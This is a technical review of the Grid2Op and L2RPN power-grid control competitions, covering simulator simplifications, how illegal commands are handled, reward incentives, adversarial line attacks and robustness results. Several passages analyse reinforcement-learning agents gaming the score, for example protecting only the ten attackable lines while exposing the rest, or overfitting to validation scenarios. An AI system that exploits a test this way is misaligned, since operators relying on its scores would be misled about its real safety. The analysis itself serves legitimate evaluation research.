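In *Need a consistent model for all "time dependant" attribute*, project contributor marota (2024) reported that after an agent had redispatched a plant, simulating the present moment with no new action seemed to apply the redispatching a second time. BDonnot, who publishes Grid2Op's releases, first replied that "simulation is not reality" and that the two need not match. He later agreed there was a bug and asked for a specification of what the function should do. The report concerned simulations of the current step, while agents normally simulate the next one.

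Agents that need quick answers have to rely on less accurate simulations. One user, DEUCE1957 (2024), listed four ways to look ahead in *Expand Observation + Action to check for game-ending topology changes*. The fastest combines the observation with the action, and the slowest copies the whole environment. The fastest method misses lines that are about to disconnect after a long overload, as DEUCE1957 pointed out in *Check for timestep_overflow on Obs + Act*. The second fastest, described in Grid2Op's *Simulator*, leaves out waiting times and automatic disconnections. Its batteries also never run down, so a plan to draw 10 megawatts from a battery for six hours can look sound even if the battery holds only enough energy for two.

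### A change of meaning during a contest

On 3 August 2020, the organisers announced on the competition forum that they had updated the simulator from Grid2Op 1.1.1 to 1.2.0 during a contest to address problems that entrants had reported (BDonnot, 2020). They encouraged everyone to upgrade because some actions, particularly in corner cases, might not mean exactly the same thing in both versions.

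The early release notes show what probably changed. One entry mentions better support for OpenAI Gym, a standard interface for training agents. BDonnot's post mentions Gym too, so this is likely to be the entry for version 1.2.0. It sets out new rules for commands that act on the ends of a line:

- Disconnecting one end, without mentioning the other, disconnects the whole line.
- Assigning one end to a busbar, without mentioning the other, reconnects the line.
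- Disconnecting one end while assigning the other to a busbar is ambiguous.

The developers also changed how they counted the effects of a command. Disconnecting a connected line in this way now counted as an action on the line alone, while the same command on an already disconnected line also counted as an action on the substation. The count could affect whether a command stayed within the limits for one step and which equipment then had to wait before it could be acted on again.

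Many agents choose from a numbered list of commands, and their neural networks learn how useful each command is. If command 57 changes its meaning, a network trained on the old version still selects it as if it had the old effect. The update could have lowered an agent's score even if the agent had never exploited a fault. No published account identifies an entrant whose score changed this way.

### Reports of exploits

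Ecosyste.ms' *Grid2op/grid2op issues and pull requests* lists entries from the project's issue tracker up to late 2024, including 14 labelled "bug", but no title clearly describes an agent benefiting from a software fault. One title refers to fetching the "true" time series through the look-ahead. If agents could read future production and consumption this way, they could plan with a perfect forecast. The title does not establish that they could, and the notes for version 1.11.0 list the issue as fixed without describing the fault.

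The title of a bug report is weak evidence of how the bug was found, because a report of an incorrect power flow may have begun with an agent that was doing suspiciously well. Marot and colleagues openly discuss flaws in the scores and describe no agent that exploited a software bug, but an entrant who found such a bug would have had a competitive reason not to disclose it.

### Physics outside the simulation

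Even without bugs, the competition environments would simplify the grid. Once per five-minute step, they calculate a steady state, meaning the currents and voltages after the grid has settled. When a line disconnects on a real grid, generators may swing against one another for several seconds, and sometimes they fail to settle. A steady-state calculation leaves out these transients, so an agent could choose a switching action that passes through an unstable state before reaching an acceptable one, and the simulator would show only the final state.

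Grid2Op also simulates a cascade as a series of steady states, calculating a new one after each round of disconnections, as the older simulator pypownet did. According to Grid2Op's introduction, it can in principle work with a solver that follows the grid through time, but the developers have not yet written the documentation for this. Topology control outside competitions is also mainly a steady-state practice, and research on controlling topology during transients is still at an early stage, according to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026).

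The environment automatically sets each generator's voltage target from prepared data or a separate controller. The documented checks after the power flow calculation are on line currents, so an agent could leave a region with unacceptably low voltage without losing points, as long as the solver still found a solution.

Agents never see the grid's frequency fall, because the prepared time series already balance production and consumption. The simulated power stations are also simpler than real ones. A large thermal plant may need hours to restart. Grid2Op has entries for a plant's minimum time on or off and its startup and shutdown costs, but the developers mark them all as unused.

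### Noisy readings and a second simulator

Competition agents have generally received exact measurements, while control-room operators work with imperfect sensors. Version 1.6.5, from around the start of 2022, added an option to add noise to the agent's measurements, to test whether its decisions remain sound when the readings are slightly wrong. A line at 98 per cent of its limit might then appear to be at 101 per cent, and an agent set to act at 100 per cent would intervene unnecessarily.

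Version 1.9.0, from mid-2023, allowed the look-ahead to use a different solver or grid model from the environment's. This tests whether an agent can cope when its predictions, like an operator's, come from an imperfect model.

AI4REALNET's *grid2op-scenario* includes noisy versions of a 36-substation and a 118-substation grid. For the smaller grid, the project also suggests training agents on a fast solver, LightSim2Grid, and evaluating them on a more precise one, PyPowsybl. It plans to test programs that disturb the agent's observations, including one that uses reinforcement learning.

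Testing an agent on a different solver could expose dependence on a quirk of one program, such as PandaPowerBackend's old treatment of isolated batteries, but not on something that both solvers leave out. For example, a second steady-state solver cannot show how the agent would handle transients. Random noise is similarly limited because it represents only scattered measurement errors. A meter that always reads 5 per cent low, or a wrong record of which circuit breakers are closed, would need a separate test.

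Grid operators' own models also differ from the real system. *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* (2026) notes that the mismatch can vary with generation, demand, the grid's layout, controller settings and equipment changes. An agent that copes with one alternative simulator has therefore faced only one of many possible mismatches. The paper proposes learning the difference from recordings of real disturbances and adding it as a correction to the operator's existing simulation. This requires aligning the recordings closely with the simulated events, and recordings with enough disturbances are scarce.

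## What happens when an agent asks for something forbidden

An agent in training tries many commands that break an operating rule or that the equipment cannot carry out. The simulator can discard the command and do nothing, deduct points, change the command to an acceptable one, or end the episode. The choice matters because an agent learns to follow a rule only if breaking it leads to a worse result.

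### What an agent learns from each response

Suppose every line is lightly loaded and the best decision is to leave the grid alone. The agent can send an empty command. It can also ask to switch a line whose waiting time is still running, and the simulator will discard the request. The grid ends up in the same state either way. If Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and the reward ignores discarded requests, then:

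Q(s, forbidden) = Q(s, nothing)

Training therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the empty command to a forbidden one. This changes when an overloaded line will disconnect in two steps, because a discarded command wastes one of them. The agent can learn the rule from such moments, but they are rare. Marot and colleagues set the limits for the 2019 contest so that the most constrained lines were overloaded about 3 per cent of the time if nobody acted.

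Adding a penalty c to the rejection changes the equation to Q(s, forbidden) = Q(s, nothing) − c. Even a very small penalty makes the empty command the better choice, although in practice the penalty must be large enough to stand out from the random variation in rewards. If the simulator instead carries out the forbidden command and then subtracts c from the reward, the agent does best to issue the command whenever it gains more than c.

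An agent learns nearly opposite habits depending on whether the simulator repairs a forbidden command or ends the episode. Suppose an agent wants to curtail wind power to relieve a line, and each megawatt curtailed gains it 1 point. The other plants can replace between 40 and 80 megawatts, with every amount equally likely, and the agent does not know which. If asking for more than the plants can replace ends the episode with a 500-point penalty, the agent should ask for 40. Each further megawatt gains at most 1 point but raises the chance of failure by one in 40, an expected loss of 12.5 points. If the simulator instead trims the excess without penalty, the agent should ask for at least 80, so that it always gets the full amount available, which averages 60 megawatts. A request for 200 would get the same result, so the agent has no reason to learn what the plants can deliver.

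An agent whose command ends the episode loses the rewards it would have received afterwards. If it earns up to 1 point per step, it loses up to 500 points with 500 steps left, but at most ten points with ten steps left. If its rewards are negative because they represent costs, ending the episode can even increase its total reward. An agent that loses 1 point per step for redispatching can avoid a 500-point loss by causing a failure with 500 steps left, so the designer needs a failure penalty of more than 500 points to deter it. The mathematical description of Grid2Op avoids this problem by keeping rewards between 0 and 1 and giving none after a failure, but users can write rewards that go below zero.

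### An illegal switching in the 2019 software

In pypownet, the response depends on which rule a command breaks. Lerousseau's code first counts the lines and substations the command would change. If there are too many, it replaces the whole command with an empty one. Otherwise it checks for lines that are broken or under maintenance, and for lines and substations still in their waiting period. It cancels only the changes to that equipment and carries out the rest.

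Suppose an agent asks to split one substation and to switch a line that it switched five minutes earlier, and the two changes together are within the limit on the number of changes allowed at once. In 2019, an agent had to wait three steps before switching the same line again, so pypownet cancels the line switching but still splits the substation.

An agent that issues an illegal command also scores zero for that step. Under the 2019 formula, the agent lost whatever credit it would otherwise have earned, so the penalty was smallest when the grid was under the most strain. An illegal command lost the agent 15 points when all 20 lines were at 50 per cent loading, but only 3.8 when they were all at 90 per cent.

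The penalty was also small compared with the score for a whole scenario. The test scenarios lasted from one to three days, or 288 to 864 steps, so a zero for one step typically lowered the total by about 0.1 to 0.35 per cent, while a blackout reduced it to zero. An agent would still have done better to leave out the cancelled part of its command, since it gained nothing from it, but a team had little reason to spend time eliminating an occasional illegal request.

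### The same command in Grid2Op

Grid2Op discards the whole command, including the legal half, and replaces it with a "do nothing" action. In the example, the substation stays as it was and the agent loses five minutes. According to Grid2Op's *Action*, the replacement has no other consequences for the game.

The software distinguishes illegal commands from ambiguous ones, which it cannot interpret, such as a request to reconnect line 999 on a grid with 20 lines. *3 Action GridManipulation.ipynb*, a Grid2Op tutorial, lists the ambiguous category as a change from pypownet. The environment replaces both illegal and ambiguous commands with an empty command. In the editions with alerts about line failures, it kept a valid alert even if it rejected the accompanying command.

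Replacing the command does not itself lower the agent's score, but the environment passes two flags to the reward function, one for illegal commands and one for ambiguous ones. A reward function can use or ignore these flags. One of Grid2Op's built-in functions gives −1 if the grid fails, −0.5 if the agent breaks a rule, and a positive reward of up to 1 otherwise. Training on this function gives an agent a reason to send an empty command instead of an illegal one, which it lacks if its reward function ignores the flags.

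After 2019, the competition's scores were based on operating costs and, as the organisers describe them, no longer penalised illegal commands. An agent could have sent one at every quiet moment of the week and scored the same as if it had sent nothing, so the loophole was harmless within the contest. It would matter more if someone later connected the agent to a system without the same filter.

Agents have enough information to avoid most illegal commands. Their observations include the remaining waiting time for every line and substation, and the look-ahead function checks whether a command is legal. Some teams use action masking, which removes forbidden commands from the agent's options before it chooses.

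A training environment may also lack the waiting-time rule. In Grid2Op's *Parameters*, the default waiting time after an agent switches a line or substation is zero. An agent trained with these defaults could learn to switch the same line at every step. In an environment with a waiting time of three steps, many of that agent's commands would do nothing.

### Commands to power stations and batteries

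Topology commands are either legal or not, but a command to change a power station's output can be partly achievable. Grid2Op therefore handles commands to power stations and batteries in several ways, and the table gives the defaults.

| Command | Response | Marked as |
|---|---|---|
| Redispatching a plant that is not controllable, such as a wind farm | Discards the command | Ambiguous |
| Redispatching a plant by more than its whole operating range | Discards the command, but may leave curtailment in place | Illegal |
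| Redispatching that conflicts with a plant's ramp limit because its schedule is also changing | Carries out what it can now and the rest later | Not marked |
| Drawing more energy from a battery than it holds | Delivers what is left | Not marked |
| Curtailing more than the other plants can replace | Ends the episode | Illegal |

In the case in the second row, Grid2Op's code from before version 1.11.0 applies any curtailment before it finds that the redispatching is impossible. The environment then replaces the command and reverses the battery's change in charge, but the developers note that they still need to make it cancel the curtailment. An agent could therefore receive an illegal flag and still get its curtailment. It would gain little, since it could have asked for the curtailment alone.

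The third row is a repair spread over several steps. Suppose a plant can raise its output by at most 10 megawatts per step and is already scheduled to raise it by 8, and the agent asks for 5 more. Only 2 of those 5 megawatts fit within the ramp limit, so the environment adds 2, keeps 5 as the target, and tries to supply the rest in later steps. *06 Redispatching Curtailment.ipynb*, another tutorial, explains that the grid can receive a different output from the one the agent asked for because of this.

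If several plants miss their targets, the environment chooses the corrections that minimise a weighted sum of squared differences:

Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − dᵢ)²

Here dᵢ is the change still needed to reach the agent's target for plant i, xᵢ is the change the plant gets, and the weight wᵢ is larger for plants with tighter ramp limits. The environment therefore tends to move the slow plants as the agent asked and use the fast ones to make up the difference. Plants the agent has never redispatched do not appear in the sum, so the environment can use them freely to restore the balance.

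When an agent asks a battery for more energy than it can supply, the environment reduces the request without leaving a trace in the result. If a battery can supply 2 more megawatt-hours and the agent asks for 60 megawatts over a five-minute step, it is asking for 5 megawatt-hours. Ignoring losses, the battery delivers 24 megawatts over the step, exactly as if the agent had asked for 24. An agent can therefore learn to ask for full power every time and leave the environment to apply the limit.

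### Curtailing 100 megawatts with 60 to spare

Curtailment receives harsher treatment because it can leave the whole grid short of power. Since version 1.7.0, all controllable plants that are running have shared the job of replacing the lost output. If an agent cuts a group of wind farms by 100 megawatts in one step and the other plants can together add only 60, the grid is 40 megawatts short, assuming demand and the market schedule stay the same.

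When an agent's command leaves no set of plant outputs that satisfies all the limits, Grid2Op ends the episode by default. According to a message in its code, such a command would damage a generator in real life. A command that is 40 megawatts too large can therefore lose the agent all its future rewards.

An optional setting trims the command instead. The calculation includes a margin of 0.01 megawatts to keep the result just inside the limit:

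- Amount to trim: 100 − 60 + 0.01 = 40.01 megawatts
- Curtailment carried out: 100 − 40.01 = 59.99 megawatts

If the agent had instead asked for 60 megawatts of curtailment and 40 of battery charging, the other plants would again have needed to supply 100 megawatts. The environment would have trimmed both requests in proportion, by about 24 and 16 megawatts.

The environment only postpones the remaining 40.01 megawatts. The agent's cap on the wind farms stays in force, and at the next step the environment tries to apply it in full. If the wind and demand hold steady and the plants can rise by another 40.01 megawatts, the agent gets its full 100-megawatt reduction after ten minutes. It would have achieved almost the same result by asking for 60 megawatts first and the full 100 five minutes later, so it has no reason to learn to ask for all 100 at once.

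Grid2Op describes the setting as possibly helpful in training but "a bit 'cheating'", because the environment uses exact knowledge of the next step to trim the command. If a team trains with the setting on but the test uses the default, a request for 100 megawatts that was harmless in training will end the episode.

An agent can trim its own commands with a helper function, which is available even when the team cannot change the environment's settings. The helper is less precise because it does not take the next step's schedule into account. Suppose a group of plants can increase output by at most 60 megawatts, and the helper cuts the agent's request to 55. If the schedule already requires 15 more megawatts from the same plants to meet rising demand, the total increase is 70 and the episode ends. The request would have had to be 45 or less. An agent that uses the helper therefore still has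 to learn how much margin to leave.

The fatal command can also come long before the failure. An agent might redispatch several plants close to their maximum in the afternoon, when demand is low, and find in the evening that they cannot increase their output any further. Grid2Op's error message mentions this case and attributes it to overuse of redispatching. A failure four hours after the command is 48 steps away, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it counts about 62 per cent as much as an immediate one. The agent also has to work out which of its many commands was the mistake.

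### The generator that balances the simulation

The slack generator alone covers all the line losses, so it can exceed its limits even when every command is feasible. Grid2Op keeps this from disturbing later steps by using each plant's planned output, not its calculated output, when it checks the next redispatching command. For example, if the slack generator has a maximum of 100 megawatts and a planned output of 95, and the power flow requires another 12 to cover losses, it produces 107 megawatts. The next check still uses the planned 95, which leaves 5 megawatts to spare.

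When an agent chooses a layout with losses that its slack generator could not cover, the simulator corrects the physically impossible result without penalizing the agent, apart from the cost of the lost energy in scores that include it. The optional check added in version 1.11.0 would end the episode, but according to Grid2Op it is off by default, so the loophole remains in environments that do not turn it on.

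The same release made the option more important by allowing users to turn off the environment's own balancing and leave it to the power-flow solver. In the curtailment example, the solver could then draw all 100 missing megawatts from the slack generator in one step, even if that generator could really add only 20. The developers advise against turning off the balancing for agents that depend on redispatching, curtailment or storage. They suggest that anyone who does so also turn on the check, to keep the simulation somewhat realistic.

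### Violations in the rankings

The published ranking for 2019 gave each team's total score and computing time, but not its number of illegal commands. During validation, entrants saw a score for each scenario and the step at which any blackout occurred. In the final test they saw only a total, so they could not tell whether they had lost points to illegal commands or to heavily loaded lines.

The leaderboard for the first 2020 edition left out entries that broke the rules, but it did not show how often the remaining agents had sent commands that the environment discarded. Two agents could therefore have had the same score even if one sent only valid commands and the other had hundreds discarded a week.

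A count of illegal commands from pypownet, the 2019 software, would have missed some cases. When pypownet cancelled part of a command and the corrected version then led to a blackout, it reported only the blackout. Grid2Op records illegal commands, ambiguous commands and failed redispatching separately at every step, so organisers who save these records could publish the counts beside the score without rerunning the agents. The counts would still omit the battery requests that the environment trims without marking them.

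## Requirements the tests left out

An agent can send only valid commands, finish every test scenario and still be unfit to run a grid, because the organisers tested only part of an operator's job. In the 2019 contest, lines failed only through overloading, and every scenario represented winter and lasted three days at most. Agents therefore lost no points if they could not handle a lightning strike, a full month of operation or summer conditions.

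### Unexpected line losses

Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* distinguishes two versions of the N-1 rule. The stricter one requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single component, without further action. The looser one allows the loss to cause an overload if the operator has a quick remedy, such as opening a switch. The remedy also has to last, and a battery that relieves the overload for five minutes might run down hours before anyone repairs the line.

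To check the rule directly, an agent would have to simulate every possible loss at every step, which takes too long on a large grid. RTE's researchers instead wrote an opponent that disconnects lines while the agent is running, so that agents could learn in training to withstand losses. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the version used on the robustness track in late 2020. Once in each 24-hour period, it could disconnect one of ten lines on the 59-line grid, and the agent could not reconnect that line for four hours.

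The opponent attacked at random times and chose the line by a weighted lottery. A line's weight was its present loading divided by its average loading. The organisers wanted the attacks to be dangerous but also spread fairly evenly over the ten lines. Suppose one line is at 54 per cent and averages 45, another is at 30 per cent and averages 20, and the other eight are at their averages. The first line has a weight of 1.2 and an 11 per cent chance of being the target. The second has a weight of 1.5 and a 14 per cent chance, although its loading is lower.

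### The 2020 cross-test

The spring 2020 contest used the same grid with planned maintenance but no opponent. Omnes and colleagues ran four leading agents and two simple baselines on both contests.

| Agent | Entered in | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet (Baidu) | Late 2020, with opponent | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen (Huawei) | Late 2020, with opponent | 63.97 | 52.42 |
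| lujixiang | Late 2020, with opponent | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 (Baidu) | Spring 2020, no opponent | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Only reconnects lines | Baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Does nothing | Baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent from the spring contest, zenghsh3, lost two-thirds of its score when the attacks began. The three later agents lost between 14 and 39 per cent, and they also did better than zenghsh3 when there were no attacks. Nobody could have told from the spring leaderboard how badly zenghsh3 would cope with a lost line.

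The results suggest that training with an opponent helps, but this was not a controlled experiment. Omnes and colleagues point out that they had only one strong agent from the spring contest. The later agents also differed from it in other ways. Baidu's second agent used an evolutionary training method that, according to Marot and colleagues, added about ten points to its score. The organisers' retrospective describes the opponent as the only difference between the two contests, but van der Sar and colleagues note that entrants in the later one could also redispatch power stations. Selection also affects the comparison, since the three later agents were included partly because they had already done well under attack.

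The best agent, Baidu's, was also uneven. In one December week, it survived an attack on a major line by taking 20 actions in four hours, some of them in sequences that the organisers thought too complex for human operators to study. It then failed under a new attack that the organisers thought a human could most probably have handled.

### What a fixed list of lines teaches

Omnes and colleagues also tested whether the agents prepared for line losses in advance. They switched the opponent off, simulated the loss of each of the ten lines at every step, and checked whether an overload followed. Baidu's agent did best on almost every scenario. The other two agents from the late-2020 contest did only about as well as the baseline that reconnects lines. They had probably earned their high scores by repairing the damage after each attack, which the competition score does not distinguish from preparing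 for it. The looser version of the N-1 rule allows such repairs if they are quick enough, but an operator who relies on the stricter version would not want either agent.

After losing any of the ten lines that the opponent could attack, Baidu's agent was less likely than the reconnecting baseline to face an overload. Omnes and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was robust across the whole grid. But they tested only those ten lines, so the result doesn't show how the agent would have handled losing one of the other 49.

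An agent can learn which lines are on the list from the attacks alone. In a simulated year, the opponent makes about 365 attacks, or roughly 36 on each listed line and none on any other. Suppose splitting a substation protects the grid if line A, which is on the list, is lost, but would cause a town to black out if line B, which is not, is lost. The agent benefits from the split whenever the opponent attacks A and is never penalized for the risk at B.

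The agent can also learn the timing of the attacks. The opponent can attack only once in each 24-hour period, so after an attack the agent can run the grid with less in reserve until the next period begins. It can also count on getting the line back after exactly four hours. Cutting reserves after losing a line would be dangerous on a real grid, where a storm that brings down one line makes the loss of a second more likely.

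One of Grid2Op's later opponents varies both the time between attacks and their length, and another can attack several areas of the grid at once. Both still choose their targets from a list of power lines. The opponent in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) also chooses from a list of lines. It waits a set period between attacks and restores each line automatically afterwards.

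### Adversaries that learn

A stronger test uses an attacker that learns which power lines are most harmful to lose. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained such an attacker by rewarding it for lowering the grid agent's reward. They let it attack only about a sixth of the lines and excluded any whose loss caused an immediate blackout. It could attack every 50 steps, or about every four hours, nearly six times as often as the competition's opponent.

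Without attacks, Baidu's winning agent from late 2020 survived the full three days, or 864 steps. It lasted an average of 155 steps when a weighted lottery like the competition's chose the attacks, and seven against the learned adversary. The agent had won a contest with this kind of lottery, so its robustness there may have depended on the slower pace of the attacks or on the particular lines in the contest.

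The attacks could also change the agents' ranking. In a test without attacks, the KAIST team's agent, which won the spring 2020 contest, scored 47.9 and the third-placed agent scored 2.7. When Pan and colleagues attacked both with an adversary trained on a different agent, the winner's score fell to −23.1 and the third-placed agent's fell to −6.8, although the winner still survived slightly longer.

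They then trained the KAIST agent further against different attackers. The table shows how many of the 864 steps each version survived on average.

| Attacker in further training | No attacks | Random attacks | Weighted lottery | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted lottery | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

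Training against random attacks helped the agent withstand random attacks but gave it no protection against the learned adversary. Training against the learned adversary helped in every test, including the one without attacks. This is better evidence than the 2020 cross-test because the underlying agent was the same throughout. However, the adversary stayed fixed during training, so a new adversary trained on the improved agent might find other weaknesses.

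Van der Sar and colleagues got a less encouraging result on the 14-substation grid, where they trained the same algorithm with and without an opponent. In tests without attacks, the agent trained without an opponent completed 78.6 per cent of its scenarios, compared with 35.4 per cent for the agent trained with one. In tests with attacks, neither agent completed any scenarios, and the agent trained with an opponent survived only slightly longer, for 5.74 per cent of the steps compared with 4.69 per cent. The grid may be too small to survive many line losses, as the 2019 organisers had feared. The attacks may also have ended most training runs so early that the agent saw little of normal operation.

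*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* reports that training rewards were lower but varied less with an opponent, and interprets this as a sign of robustness. The smaller variation could equally mean that the runs failed at similar points.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes newer tests that falsified the agent's readings without disturbing the grid. Under random errors, and under small errors calculated to make the agent's best action look worse, the agent mostly kept more than 90 per cent of its normal reward and survival time. When the readings were falsified by a program that had learned when and how to interfere, the agent kept less than 30 per cent. That program could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, so larger errors, rather than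 better timing, may explain some of the difference.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) removed a power line at the start of each test. An ordinary learned agent survived only 50 of 200 steps, down from 164 under normal conditions, while a version with a safety layer survived all 200. The evidence is weak because there were only 20 episodes, each shorter than 17 hours, and the paper still contains a drafting note about missing figures. According to its appendix, the agent could only do nothing or disconnect another line, which are both poor options after a line has been lost.

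### Longer runs

After the 2019 contest, the organisers ran three leading agents on month-long scenarios. Lebron James failed five, Smart Dispatcher nine and LearningRL 11, although Lebron James and LearningRL had finished every test scenario in the contest. Marot and colleagues do not state how many month-long scenarios they ran, but they describe a set of 50 elsewhere in the paper. If they used that set, the failure rates were 10, 18 and 22 per cent.

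The organisers had given entrants these scenarios for training, so unfamiliar data is not the obvious explanation. A short test can easily miss occasional failures, and the ten test scenarios together covered no more than 30 days. An agent that fails one month in ten, with the same risk every day, has at least a 90 per cent chance of passing a test of that length. The organisers made their test more demanding than 30 ordinary days by including some difficult ones, but still concluded that they should adjust or add to their selection criteria.

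They also noticed that Lebron James kept drifting away from the reference layout, in which every line is in service and each substation forms a single junction. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020) notes that real operators prefer this layout. Each split substation leaves the current fewer paths, and returning to the reference layout can be slow. In 2019, an agent could change only one substation per step, so undoing six splits would have taken at least half an hour, while an overloaded line disconnected after ten minutes.

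Marot and colleagues thought the drift might cause trouble in long scenarios, but the monthly results do not show that it did. Lebron James had the fewest failures of the three, and LearningRL, which used only two substations and could hardly drift, had the most. The drift and the monthly failures were both shortfalls that did not affect the contest score.

Many later entrants added rules that restore the reference layout when the grid is calm. Even without these rules, the late-2020 test would have limited the effects of drift from that layout, because the test consisted of separate weeks and Grid2Op starts from the reference layout by default. Operators of a real grid start each week with the layout left from the week before.

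Researchers now often use four-week scenarios on the 14-substation grid, but an average survival time can still hide important failures. An agent that survives 98 per cent of the four weeks on average may have failed immediately in one run in 50, or about 13 hours before the end of every run.

### Unfamiliar scenarios

The organisers received more than 2,700 submissions during the development phase of the late-2020 contest, when entrants could see how long their agents survived in each validation scenario. An entrant could keep any change that raised the validation score, even if it suited only the weeks covered by those scenarios.

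Marot and colleagues blame this kind of overfitting for the 10 points that UN-aiGridOperator lost in the final test. The organisers drew the validation and test scenarios from the same statistical distribution, so the test weeks were new but no more unusual than the validation weeks. The other top teams kept their order and had similar scores in both phases, so it is unlikely that the test was just harder.

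On the adaptability track, the organisers deliberately varied the share of renewable energy. They gave entrants training data for grids with shares of 10 to 30 per cent, then tested the agents at 17, 22, 27 and 32 per cent. The seven scenarios that no agent completed were all at 27 or 32 per cent.

A higher share of renewables made the scenarios both less familiar to the agents, which had never trained at 32 per cent, and physically harder. The results do not separate the two effects. Three of the seven scenarios, two of them at 27 per cent, looked impossible to the organisers because many lines were already overloaded at the start. The other failures at 32 per cent looked difficult but possible, and all involved moving a large amount of renewable power away from the same substation.

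A good result on new scenarios can also be misleading. Subramanian and colleagues trained an agent on a single week and reported success in 965 of 1,000 weeks. They counted a week as a success if the agent completed it at least once in 14 or more attempts. That makes sense for a tool that suggests options to a human operator, but an agent working alone gets only one attempt. An agent that succeeds on only one attempt in five has about a 96 per cent chance of completing a given week at least once in 14 attempts.

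The 1,000 weeks also posed similar problems, because every overload occurred on the same line. In 943 of the 965 successful weeks, the agent's best run used one or both of the same two substation changes and no others. The test included no line failures, so it could not show whether those changes left the grid vulnerable to them.

The layout of the grid can also be unfamiliar, for example when several lines are out for repair. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) notes that earlier work had tested learned controllers on unfamiliar patterns of production and demand, and presents the first study that tests them on unfamiliar layouts.

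### Gaming or poor generalisation

Most of these failures can be read as poor generalisation. The agents learned to keep the grid running in the conditions they trained on, but some of what they learned did not carry over to other conditions. When the organisers tested an ability the agents lacked, the agents lost points, as UN-aiGridOperator did.

Some of it could also arguably be called gaming. Spare capacity is useful to an agent only if something might go wrong, and training will tend to use up any reserve that the score does not reward. The organisers intended the opponent to represent the N-1 problem in general, so an agent that protects ten lines by exposing the other 49 would score well in a way they did not intend, whether or not its team knew.

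UN-aiGridOperator's result fits both readings. Overfitting did not improve the team's final score, but the team had won an earlier stage of the contest. The organisers judged that stage on the validation scenarios and offered prizes of a few hundred dollars. If the team won it because of overfitting, it benefited from a weakness in the test. The organisers do not report how the other entries in that stage would have ranked on new scenarios.

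An experiment could decide between the two readings of the fixed list. Researchers could train the same agent with and without the opponent, then simulate the loss of every line on the grid. If training with the opponent helped the grid withstand the loss of listed lines and made no difference for the others, the agent would merely have failed to generalise. If it left the grid less able to withstand the loss of unlisted lines, the agent would have traded that security for points. Omnes and colleagues left a longer list of attackable lines to future work, and until someone runs the comparison, the fixed list remains a gap that agents may be exploiting.

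## Removing actions before the agent chooses

Action masking removes illegal actions from the agent's options at each step, based on the rules that apply to the grid's current state. Most L2RPN teams also permanently reduced the set of actions, mainly because the full set was too large to learn from.

### How a mask works

An agent typically gives each action a numerical score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With a mask, the software first works out which actions the rules allow. It sets the probability of every other action to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 1, and draws an action from them. If zᵢ is the score of action i, and mᵢ is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one, the agent chooses action i with probability:

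pᵢ = mᵢ exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ mⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* gets the same result by replacing each forbidden action's score with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero.

Suppose an agent has five options, the waiting time for line A is still running, and line B is under maintenance.

| Action | Probability before masking | Allowed now | Probability after masking |
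|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | Yes | 0.20 |
| Split substation 4 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.40 |
| Split substation 7 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.40 |
| Switch line A | 0.40 | No | 0 |
| Reconnect line B | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The allowed actions had a total probability of 0.50, so rescaling doubles each action's probability. Without the mask, the agent would have sent an illegal command half the time, and Grid2Op would have replaced it with "do nothing".

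A forbidden action's score has no effect on the masked probabilities, so training on those probabilities does not push the score down. An agent trained with a mask may therefore never learn to avoid illegal commands, and it will probably issue some if it is later run without the mask.

The graph-enhanced agents have a separate set of options for each piece of equipment. A generator has four options: disconnect it, connect it to busbar 1, connect it to busbar 2, or leave it alone. A consumer has three, because disconnecting it would end the episode, and a line has six. While equipment is under maintenance or in a waiting period, the mask removes every option except leaving it alone.

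Masks that check each piece of equipment separately are less suited to rules about combinations, such as the limit of one substation per step. They would let the agent move a generator at one substation and a consumer at another in the same step, because each move is legal on its own. The paper's training reward is also zero for illegal commands, which provides some protection against cases the mask misses.

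The paper's main experiments all use the mask. They compare ways of describing the grid, and training with and without an opponent. The results show that masked agents can learn to run a five-substation grid, but not how much the mask helped. To measure its effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without it, then compare their survival and how many illegal commands they issue. Illegal commands should fall to zero for every rule the mask covers. Survival would probably improve most when an overloaded line leaves only a few steps to act.

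A mask can also enforce another program's decision. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization*, by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, describes a layered design in which one agent selects a substation and a mask restricts a second agent to actions at that substation.

### From 70,000 actions to a few hundred

Masking illegal commands still leaves an enormous number of legal ones. If a substation has n pieces of equipment, of which k are generators, consumers or batteries and the rest are lines, van der Sar and colleagues give the number of usable arrangements on two busbars as:

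2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵏ − 1)

Each of the n pieces of equipment at a substation can go on either busbar, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements, but half are duplicates because swapping the two busbars changes nothing. Subtracting the arrangements that leave a busbar with equipment but no line gives the usable number. A substation with four lines, one generator and one consumer has 32 − 3 = 29 usable arrangements, and a fifth line raises the number to 61.

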